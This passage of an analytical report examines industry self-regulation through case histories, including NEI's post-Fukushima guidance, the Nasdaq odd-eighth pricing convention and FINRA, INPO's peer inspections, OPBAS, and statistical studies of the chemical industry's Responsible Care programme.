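Stetkar also found a gap involving dams. Companies could store emergency equipment below the expected flood level if they would have time to move it, and NEI told them to expect hours or days of warning after a dam failure. They did not have to assume any other problem at the same time, but an earthquake could both break an upstream dam and damage the plant, so workers might have to move pumps through rubble before the water arrived. The staff answered that a separate review of flood hazards would cover upstream dams, and that some additions would exceed their authority under the order.

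Stetkar predicted that companies would resist changes after they had bought equipment and trained people to use it, and he wanted a small addition to the guide straight away. The staff said that companies already knew they might have to move equipment later. The NRC later confirmed that companies had initially designed their strategies for design-basis hazards. In March 2015 the Commission agreed that plants needed to address the new flood estimates. NEI wrote a method for reassessing the plans, but didn't finish the part for the most severe earthquakes until September 2016. The NRC endorsed it in February 2017, several weeks after the final deadline for operating plants to comply with the original order.

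The committee also criticised a rule about spare equipment. The rule required a site with two reactors to have either three sets of pumps or two larger pumps that could each serve both reactors. Losing two of the three smaller pumps would leave one reactor without a pump, while losing both larger ones would leave both reactors without. Stetkar remarked that people will try to save money on a pump if they can. Bowman called this a fair comment and promised to consider it.

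### The author as lobbyist

NEI continued to lobby on the rule that its guide would serve. In *Industry Concern with the Wording of the Drill and Exercises Requirements*, a letter to the NRC's executive director for operations, NEI's vice president Joseph Pollock (2017) supported issuing the rule but raised the industry's concern about how the draft dealt with drills. In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a general regulation, which requires companies to train staff but contains no separate requirement for drills. The sequence does not show that the letter caused the omission. The dual role is still awkward, because NEI was telling companies how to prepare for an emergency while also arguing about how they should have to practise for one.

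This history doesn't show whether the guide made plants safer. By June 2012 companies had already bought some equipment, and the staff expected progress reports from about 65 sites. But the order was binding, so companies would also have bought equipment under a guide written by the NRC. No such guide was written, so NEI's can't be compared with it. No American plant has since had an accident like Fukushima's, which would have tested the equipment.

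The NRC also had unusual advantages. It could order every company to act, it employed engineers who could argue with NEI line by line, and it had an expert committee to criticise both sides. An agency without these advantages might have endorsed the May draft unchanged. The NRC still endorses NEI guidance. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, in June 2026 it endorsed an NEI text on how companies may change their plants. NEI had issued that text in January 2024, so the Fukushima guide probably moved faster because of the emergency.

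### Bank guidance with Treasury approval

The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) writes guidance for British financial firms. Its members are trade associations, including those for banks, building societies and insurers. The associations fund the guidance, industry practitioners do much of the drafting, and anyone can read it for free.

The law requires a bank to check who its customers are, and to do more checks where the risk of money laundering is higher, but it leaves much of the detail open. The JMLSG's guidance explains which documents can establish a customer's identity, when a bank should ask where money came from, and what differs for particular businesses, such as private banking.

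The Treasury can refuse to approve the text, which would then be little more than an advisory handbook. If the Treasury approves it, the money-laundering regulations require supervisors and courts to take it into account, as they must with the approved guidance for lawyers. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone in a regulated firm who fails to report a suspicion of money laundering can go to prison for up to five years. A court deciding whether that person committed the offence must consider whether they followed approved guidance. The FCA also commits in its rulebook to consider the JMLSG's text when it decides whether a firm has broken the FCA's own rules on money-laundering controls.

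Neither a court nor the FCA has to agree with the guidance. If a bank checks a new customer's passport as the JMLSG recommends, and the customer turns out to be laundering money, the bank's compliance counts in its favour, but the FCA may still conclude that the pattern of payments should have made the bank suspicious. A bank may also use a different check, but it may have to justify that choice.

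The public can see less of the bargaining here than in the nuclear case. The JMLSG consults on drafts, but the Treasury does not normally publish a list of exceptions the way the NRC does, so a reader of the approved text can't tell whether officials demanded major changes or accepted what they received.

The best evidence that the guidance matters is in the FCA's penalty notices, which often quote it to show what a bank should have done. A standard written by the industry can therefore be used to punish one of its members. But the notices cover only firms that the FCA caught, so they cannot show whether other banks stop more criminals because of the guidance. A comparison over time would be difficult, because banks have never had the regulations without the guidance. The JMLSG began issuing guidance in 1990, three years before Britain's first money-laundering regulations.

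### Advice that binds other inspectors

A shop chain with branches across Britain may deal with dozens of local councils, whose inspectors can interpret the same law differently. The Primary Authority scheme, which began in 2009, lets a business partner with one council and rely on its advice elsewhere. The government opened the scheme to trade associations in 2013. The Association of Convenience Stores, for example, has had a partnership with trading standards officers in Surrey on matters such as age-restricted sales.

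The association or the council can draft the advice, but the council must endorse it. The association then passes this *assured advice* to members who have joined the partnership. If another council proposes action against one of these members, it must normally notify the primary authority first. The primary authority has five working days to decide whether the action conflicts with its advice, and can block the action if it does. An inspector may act without waiting when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. A council that disagrees with a block can take the dispute to the national government.

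Assured advice can therefore stop enforcement before a case begins, a protection that neither the NRC nor the Treasury offers. It protects only firms that followed the advice, and only in areas of law that the partnership covers. It is also limited to members that the association has enrolled, which gives firms a reason to join. The FCA, by contrast, insisted that the guidance it confirmed be open to everyone.

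The council can charge the association for its work, but only enough to cover its costs. That limits the profit from lenient advice, but the council may still want to keep a partnership that pays for its staff, and an association can choose which council to approach. Firms that choose their own auditors create a similar problem. The safeguards are that a council can refuse to assure a text and that other councils have a reason to challenge advice they consider weak.

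Counts of partnerships and participating businesses can show how widely assured advice is used, but they show little about its effect on safety. If enforcement against participating shops fell, the advice might have helped them comply, or it might have blocked cases that other councils were right to bring. Finding out which would require inspections of participating shops and similar shops outside the scheme, by inspectors who didn't know which shops were participating.

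### Data-protection codes and their monitors

Unlike the other three arrangements, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for an independent monitor of the firms that sign up to a code of conduct. Article 40 lets associations that represent a category of firms write a code explaining how the regulation applies to those firms. A national data-protection authority reviews the draft and can refuse it. If the code covers activities in several EU countries, the authority must ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion before approving it.

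For private firms, Article 41 requires a monitoring body accredited by a data-protection authority. The body must show that it is expert, independent and free of conflicts of interest, and that it can handle complaints. It must check whether firms that sign the code comply with it, suspend or exclude violators where appropriate, and tell the authority when it does so. A monitor that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An association may house the monitor if it can keep the monitor sufficiently separate; otherwise it needs an outside organisation. The firms typically pay for the monitoring through fees, so the monitor's independence depends on the authority's supervision as well as the monitor's own rules.

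A firm gets fairly little in return. It can use its adherence as one element in showing that it complies with the GDPR, and an authority must take adherence into account when deciding on a fine. The authority can still investigate and punish the firm.

Few associations have completed the process. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and regulators approved the first two codes for use across the EU three years later, both for cloud computing companies. By the end of 2024 there were at least three EU-wide codes, the newest for companies that provide services for clinical research. National authorities had also approved codes for use in a single country. Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, approved its first code in 2024, for private investigators.

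Take-up may be slow because independent monitoring is too expensive for most associations, because the legal benefit is too small to justify serious effort, or because the approval process is at fault. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the number of approved codes is not enough to tell them apart. A better test would be to offer firms in one sector a stronger legal benefit, keep the monitoring rules the same, and see whether that sector's associations submit more codes.

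## Case histories: industry bodies that enforce rules on their own members

A monitor under the GDPR can expel a firm from a code of conduct, but the firm stays in business. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had much more power over American stockbrokers. It wrote rules for them, inspected their offices, and could fine them or bar them from the industry. It also owned the market where many of them made their money.

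### The association that owned a stock market

In 1938 Congress provided for an industry body to police share dealing outside the stock exchanges, and brokers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) a year later. In 1971 the association opened Nasdaq, an electronic market. By the mid-1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States, and the NASD was both its owner and its main regulator.

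Investors on Nasdaq traded through dealers called market makers. Each dealer posted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and income to dealers. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar. If the best prices were $20.25 and $20.50, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. A dealer that offered to sell at $20.375 would have cut the loss to $125.

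Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth, such as $20.375, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, including Apple. The spread on those shares therefore almost never fell below 25 cents. They could not explain this by the amount of trading or the other usual influences on spreads, and raised the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

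*Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft abruptly began using odd eighths far more on 27 May 1994, the second day of newspaper coverage of the findings. Average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Publicity may not have been the only cause. On 24 May, NASD officials had met dealers at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns, where one senior official urged them to narrow their spreads.

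Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the missing prices could also be explained without collusion, by the way dealers handled orders together with the economic characteristics of each share. A dealer normally filled its own customers' orders at the best price on the system, even if another dealer was offering that price. A dealer that narrowed the spread therefore reduced all dealers' income and won few extra orders.

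The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the NASD, had better evidence than either side. Its staff obtained thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and questioned traders under oath. In its 1996 report on the NASD and Nasdaq, the SEC described a convention that dealers taught to new recruits. Dealers whose buying and selling prices for a share were at least 75 cents apart were supposed to quote only in quarters of a dollar. More than 80 percent of the domestic shares in Nasdaq's main tier fitted the pattern. Dealers who broke the convention received angry calls, and others refused to trade with some of them. One trader recalled giving in as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted".

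The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. Godek's argument could explain that difference, since a better price on Instinet did not oblige dealers to give their customers a better price on Nasdaq. It explains the telephone calls less well, because if each dealer had independently preferred to quote in quarters, nobody would have needed to enforce the habit. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC did not claim there was one.

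### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed it with the NASD's lawyers and market surveillance staff present. One member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that narrowing a spread would bring telephone calls. The committee decided that this was a matter for the Security Traders Association of New York, a trade association whose newsletter had called breaking the convention unethical less than a year earlier.

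Two years later a senior NASD official described the missing prices and the peer pressure in a memo, and recommended protecting dealers that competed on price. The association's top managers received the memo but opened no investigation. When *Forbes* reported the calls in 1993, the same official told his colleagues he believed the report. After the economists published their study, the NASD issued public denials and paid for research to discredit it. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD stop publication for $1,000.

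The SEC blamed this partly on the NASD's ownership of Nasdaq. Managers worried about wide spreads mainly because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange, so they treated the problem as a commercial one. Dealers also had direct control over discipline. NASD staff needed permission from a committee of industry members to bring a case, and similar committees then decided it. The NASD's by-laws reserved a majority of board seats for member firms.

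Formal cases against large firms were rare until the SEC took an interest. The SEC figures below cover firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange.

| Violation | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to honour a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Reporting trades late or wrongly | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

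The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994. Cases over trade reports and unhonoured prices rose in 1995, which fits the prediction that a self-regulatory organisation investigates more when it fears the government will step in. The scandal that alarmed the SEC also brought in more complaints, though, so this is not a clean test. Cases over wide spreads began to rise earlier, as the spreads attracted public criticism, but the rule behind those cases may have done harm. It tied the spread each dealer could quote to the narrowest spreads in the same share, which gave dealers another reason to stop one another from narrowing spreads.

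The NASD was stricter with brokerages that heavily used its Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at the dealers' posted prices. Dealers disliked these firms. The NASD listed a special phone number for reporting violations by users of the system, ran surprise sweeps, and held up membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use it heavily. When those firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honour their prices, an NASD committee threw out most of them, using criteria that contradicted the association's own rule.

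The dominant members of the NASD wanted light enforcement for themselves and heavy enforcement for their rivals. The total number of cases could therefore have made the association look strict even if it was lenient with its dominant members. The enforcement model of DeMarzo and colleagues leaves out this conflict because it treats members as a single group with a shared interest in light enforcement.

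Government oversight also failed, and the SEC accepted a share of the responsibility for what happened in the 1990s. An official study in 1963 had already found dealers refusing to honour prices and committees of members setting wide spreads. Until 1975 the SEC had few ways to punish an industry body short of ending its registration, which was so drastic that it hardly ever did so. After that it could censure such bodies and order changes, but it still learned of the pricing convention long after the NASD did.

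### Separation and the creation of FINRA

The NASD had already asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. The committee recommended putting the market and the regulator into separate subsidiaries and giving the public at least half the seats on each board. The separation took effect in April 1996 with the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996).

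In its settlement that August, the NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Industry members lost their power to block cases, and professional hearing officers took over as chairs of disciplinary panels, although industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also had to build an electronic record that traced each order from receipt to execution, so that its staff could find violations without waiting for complaints.

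As well as relying on better governance, the SEC wrote new rules that made dealers show the public customers' better-priced orders and the better prices that dealers themselves offered on systems such as Instinet. Barclay and colleagues found in 1999 that spreads fell sharply after these rules took effect. Competition from newly visible prices probably caused much of this fall, and nobody can say how much the new boards contributed. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argued that dealers could punish one another because each quote carried a dealer's name, and they still found signs of anticompetitive behaviour in their data. On that view, anonymous quotes would be a better remedy than public members on a committee.

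Both subsidiaries still belonged to the NASD, which kept the market for another ten years. The SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006) dealt with the rules needed once Nasdaq operated as a separate exchange. In 2007 the NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which some proposals for AI use as a model.

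FINRA receives no taxpayer money. It charges brokerages fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of people they register, and it also collects fines. Relying on fees gives it a reason to avoid antagonising large members. It also gains from fining members, so its policy restricts what it can spend fine money on. Its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Members elect some of the industry governors, with seats set aside for small, medium and large firms.

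The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It can also inspect FINRA, censure it or remove its officers. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC, which can overturn the penalty, and then to a federal court. These powers go well beyond the veto in the delegation model.

Even so, FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, missed Allen Stanford's fraud. Stanford, a Texas financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through an American brokerage that the NASD regulated. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that the NASD had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had doubted whether they had authority over the certificates, which an offshore bank issued. By then the regulator had been separate from Nasdaq's management for years and had a board on which the industry lacked a majority,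 but neither reform could resolve the staff's doubts about their authority to investigate.

### Alpine and the price of waiting for review

Most of FINRA's critics in recent lawsuits have the opposite complaint, that a private body has too much power over firms and too little supervision. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the best-known case. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts that FINRA accused Alpine in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022, a hearing panel ruled against Alpine and ordered it to pay customers more than $2.3 million and stop the violations. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in October 2022 to have FINRA's powers declared unconstitutional.

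In April 2023 FINRA began a faster procedure to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had broken the order more than 35,000 times and taken more than $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. Expulsion could have destroyed the business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through this procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out.

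The judges disagreed about how much supervision is enough. As Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains, the majority thought that a fresh SEC review after FINRA had acted would usually suffice, except in cases of expulsion. Judge Justin Walker would have struck down FINRA's enforcement activities altogether. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to take up the larger question, but the justices declined. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), the Justice Department had opposed the request, partly because Alpine had already won on the narrower question.

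FINRA responded by changing its rules. Under the proposal that FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* describes, an expulsion in a fast-track case, or a penalty with similar effects, cannot take effect until the SEC finishes its review or the firm waives its right to one. This protects a firm from a mistaken expulsion, but if FINRA is right about the firm, customers keep paying the unreasonable fees during the wait.

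In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She held that FINRA was a private body under sufficient SEC control, so the president did not have to appoint its officers. She did not decide whether firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned to appeal the ruling.

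The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2026 that FINRA could discipline a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but the court also raised doubts about cases without juries (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In a separate case, a broker asked the Supreme Court to review FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

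Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, spent about ten years in FINRA and SEC proceedings over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. According to New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), FINRA took four years over the case, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a second round at both took another two. The Alliance, a campaigning law group that supports Black in court, blames weak supervision by the SEC and says that its commissioners rarely know what FINRA is investigating. But the SEC's four-year review was itself the longest delay after FINRA's decision. More reviews of this kind would make FINRA more accountable, but they would also make cases like Black's slower.

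A federal district judge dismissed Black's own lawsuit in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* emphasises the judge's remark that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design". The foundation represents Black, and its headline overstates the result because the judge left the matter to the appeals court.

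The SEC sometimes overrules FINRA. It threw out $1.6 million in fines against Scottsdale Capital Advisors (an affiliate of Alpine) and three of its officers. In The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*, the firm's lawyers called such a reversal extremely rare. Rare reversals could mean that FINRA usually gets its cases right or that the SEC usually defers to it. To find out which, someone would have to rehear a random sample of cases without knowing the original results.

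Appeals can also come too late to prevent some of the harm. In a lawsuit summarised in Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026), Boustead Securities and others argue that FINRA's public complaint can cut a firm off from the market before any SEC review. The allegation is plausible because securities firms depend on other firms' willingness to trade with them. FINRA may make some changes without a court order. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, FINRA appears open to outside recommendations for a more transparent enforcement process.

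### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better reputation than the NASD ever had, even though its members run it and its inspection reports are secret. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies also had a selfish reason, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

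Joseph Rees made this the theme of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO. A utility that ran a plant badly endangered the other utilities, so INPO's members had reason to want strict enforcement against one another. The Nasdaq dealers were in nearly the opposite position, because a dealer that kept its spreads wide helped other dealers at investors' expense. Most of the utilities also sold electricity in protected territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew and could often recover the cost of improvements from customers.

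INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work, check maintenance and training, and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which exceed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) minimum requirements. INPO discusses the findings with the company's management and gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5.

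Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored. An executive with a poor score had to sit among peers who knew that his plant put theirs at risk. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that utilities own and buy property insurance from, also takes the scores into account when it sets premiums. It requires INPO membership, so leaving INPO would be far more expensive than leaving an ordinary trade association.

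Peer pressure didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Rees treats the NRC as essential to INPO's authority, and Peach Bottom supports that view, because the executives ignored INPO's private criticism until the government closed their plant.

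INPO leaves lobbying to other organisations. Since 1994 the main one has been the Nuclear Energy Institute, which also writes the guidance that the NRC endorses. An INPO inspector who finds a weak emergency drill therefore has no colleagues lobbying for fewer drills. But the same companies fund INPO and the Institute, and utility executives fill INPO's board, so the separation does not make INPO independent of the industry.

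After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety body modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. It wanted the new body kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because lobbying had compromised the institute's credibility on safety. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside the institute. The commission had also recognised that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities did and guard their technology more closely, which makes peer inspection harder.

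### The cost of secrecy

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly about mistakes. A control-room operator may well say less to an inspector if a newspaper or lawyer could later obtain the notes. NRC officials can read the reports but do not normally keep copies, because doing so would expose the reports to freedom-of-information requests.

Critical Mass, a campaign group linked to Public Citizen, tried to get the NRC to release a different set of documents, INPO's analyses of safety incidents. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not usually release such material. The judges accepted that forced publication could make INPO less willing to share information with the government. As a result, people who live near a reactor can't read the assessments made by its most knowledgeable inspectors.

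Secrecy also makes it hard to judge INPO. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much less frequent during the 1980s, and plants later ran for far more of the year. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. With access to all of INPO's scores, researchers could check whether plants that INPO rated poorly went on to have more incidents, or improved faster than plants that only the NRC had criticised.

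In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Only a thin layer of stainless steel still held back the cooling water. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO, the industry's own oversight body, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had caught it. Having two inspectors gives less protection than it seems to if both rely on what the plant tells them about its condition.

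### British professions lose a job

In Britain, lawyers and accountants handle transactions that criminals can use to hide money, such as buying a house or setting up a company. Until the government decided to change the system, 22 professional bodies supervised most of these lawyers' and accountants' compliance with the money-laundering regulations. Some of these bodies also represented their members, while others, such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority, were separate from the body that represented the profession.

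In 2018 the government created the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) to oversee the professional bodies that supervise their own members. It is part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the professional bodies fund it. In its first findings, in 2019, OPBAS reported that nearly a quarter of the bodies carried out no supervision, and almost a fifth had not worked out which members they were supposed to supervise. It also found that many accountancy bodies put representing their members ahead of supervising them, and that some worried members would leave if they became stricter.

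They had good reason to worry, because many accountants can choose among several bodies. A strict body can lose subscriptions to a lenient one, much as a strict auditor can lose clients. Setting up more bodies would have given accountants more choice and increased the pressure to be lenient.

Most of the bodies soon produced the policies and procedures that OPBAS had asked for. OPBAS then moved from checking these documents to testing whether they worked in practice. In 2021 it reported that about four in five bodies lacked an effective way of focusing supervision on their riskiest members. In 2023 it found that none of the bodies it had assessed was fully effective in every area. These findings don't necessarily mean that supervision had deteriorated, because OPBAS was now applying a harder test.

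OPBAS could order a professional body to act, criticise it publicly, or recommend that the Treasury remove it as a supervisor, but could not fine it. Removal was awkward because someone else would have had to take over supervising the body's members. In 2023 the Treasury consulted on four options: stronger powers for OPBAS, fewer professional bodies, one public supervisor for the professions, and one supervisor for every business under the regulations. In October 2025 it chose the third option and named the FCA as the supervisor.

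Professional bodies objected that the FCA knew less about legal and accountancy work and that firms would have to deal with another regulator. Both concerns are reasonable, because the professional bodies will still regulate the rest of their members' conduct. Public supervision also does not guarantee better results. The tax authority, HMRC, supervised accountants who belonged to no professional body, and it too faced criticism for weak supervision. The change needed legislation, so the bodies the Treasury had decided to replace had to continue supervising in the meantime.

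This replacement has been slow, as Kruck's account of credit rating agencies would lead us to expect. The decision came more than seven years after OPBAS started work. But the FCA already supervised banks for money laundering, so the Treasury had an option that American regulators lacked when they tried to do without credit ratings. None of the 22 bodies controlled the whole market either.

### How the safeguards compare

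| Safeguard | Where it applied | What it failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entities | Regulator and market at the NASD from 1996; INPO and the nuclear lobby | Missed warnings about Stanford; undetected corrosion at Davis-Besse |
| Public majority on the board | The NASD from 1996, then FINRA | Missed warnings about Stanford |
| Government review | The SEC over the NASD; OPBAS over professional bodies | Nasdaq's pricing convention; years of weak supervision of accountants and lawyers |
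| Power to replace the body | The SEC; the British Treasury | Long delays before anyone used it, or no use at all |

The last column can't show which safeguard works best, because a safeguard may have prevented failures that nobody recorded. It does suggest that the safeguards address different problems. Separation removes a particular temptation. Once Nasdaq had its own management, for example, officials investigating dealers had less reason to worry about losing share listings to New York. But separation doesn't give inspectors more skill or wider authority, and acting on the missed warnings about Stanford would have required both.

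A public majority on the board can stop members from voting down a strict rule, but it has less influence on individual cases. At the NASD, dealers held much of their power through committees that decided whom to prosecute and which applicants to admit, so changing only the main board would have left that power in place. Public members also depend on staff for information. The 1992 memorandum about Nasdaq's missing prices went to the top managers, and a board member they did not tell would not have known to ask about the problem.

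Government review is more useful when the government examines firms directly. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant, so it can compare their findings with INPO's and act without INPO's help. OPBAS mainly examined the professional bodies and their files. The SEC could inspect brokerages, but it did not analyse dealers' prices closely until outsiders had warned of a problem. Abbott and colleagues' argument that two watchdogs make capture harder depends on both of them watching the firms.

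A threat to replace an industry body is credible only if a successor is ready. Britain had one in the FCA. The SEC would have needed thousands more staff to take over from the NASD, so it ordered reforms and left the association in charge. INPO is unusual because the NRC already regulates every plant, so if INPO closed, the United States would lose a demanding set of inspections but still have a nuclear regulator.

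Two university economists uncovered Nasdaq's pricing convention, which none of these safeguards had caught, and they could do so because the prices were public. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can examine INPO's scores in the same way, and accountants' clients know little about how supervisors choose which accountants to inspect. An industry body could keep interviews and incident reports confidential while publishing scores, penalties and the number of inspections, perhaps after a delay. Plant managers might then argue harder over every score, and INPO might hesitate to give a low one, so the benefits of publication would have to be weighed against a possible loss of candour.

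## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members

Nobody can compare members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with non-members, because every American nuclear operator belongs to it. The chemical industry is easier to study because only about one American chemical firm in ten belonged to the industry's main association in the 1990s, and federal law requires plants that handle enough toxic chemicals to report their emissions every year, whether or not their owners are members.

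The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes did not set emission limits. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could have met by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own companies' progress. The association did not require outside inspections and had not expelled any member for failing to follow the codes.

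### Members improved more slowly

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type. They combined the results for each firm's plants into one score and measured how it changed from year to year.

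In 1990 members tended to be dirtier than other firms of their type. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. From then until 1996 they improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members (standard error 0.014). The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

King and Lenox also compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, which removes permanent differences between firms. The gap grew to 0.070 points, but the standard error rose to 0.040, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.148 points slower to 0.008 points faster. This method depends on firms that changed status, and few did. Membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms in six years.

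A third calculation also included the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the firms outside it. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group, because the programme changed their behaviour too. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

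These results fit the prediction that members of an association that neither inspects nor expels will do no better than similar firms outside it. They give weaker support to the idea that poor performers join to improve their reputation for safety. Most members never separately chose to join Responsible Care, because they already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme. A heavily polluting company also has good reasons to pay for a lobbying organisation, whether or not membership improves its reputation. King and Lenox also found no sign that the membership was becoming more polluting over time.

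### Why a good record proves little

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no evidence that membership reduced pollution, even though member plants improved faster than others. Pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at member plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6 percent at other plants.

Both findings can be true because the two groups started from different emission levels. Suppose a member plant cuts its emissions by 30 percent, from 100 tonnes to 70, while a non-member cuts its emissions by 10 percent, from 20 tonnes to 18. If non-member plants that also started at 100 tonnes typically got down to 65, the member probably did worse than it would have outside the programme. Dirty plants often have cheap improvements left to make. Some also look dirty only because of an accidental release that is unlikely to recur the next year.

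The same caution applies to the association's current figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 39 percent cut in their sulphur oxide emissions relative to output. Working out how much of this the programme achieved would require an estimate of what the same plants would have emitted without it.

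Adjusting for size and past pollution helps, but firms also choose whether to belong, and their reasons may affect their pollution. This *self-selection* problem can bias a comparison either way. The programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they are struggling and want advice, and better than it is if they join because they have already decided to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by using *instrumental variables*, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, so all its plants are more likely to become member plants. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so a change there can be attributed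 to membership. This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. The two economists ran tests that could have exposed such a problem and found none, but no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

Their working paper covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and measures toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Before they corrected for self-selection, membership was associated with roughly 24 percent more pollution. After the correction, the estimate was 5 percent more, with a 95 percent interval from 2 percent less to 12 percent more. The version they published in 2013 used 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

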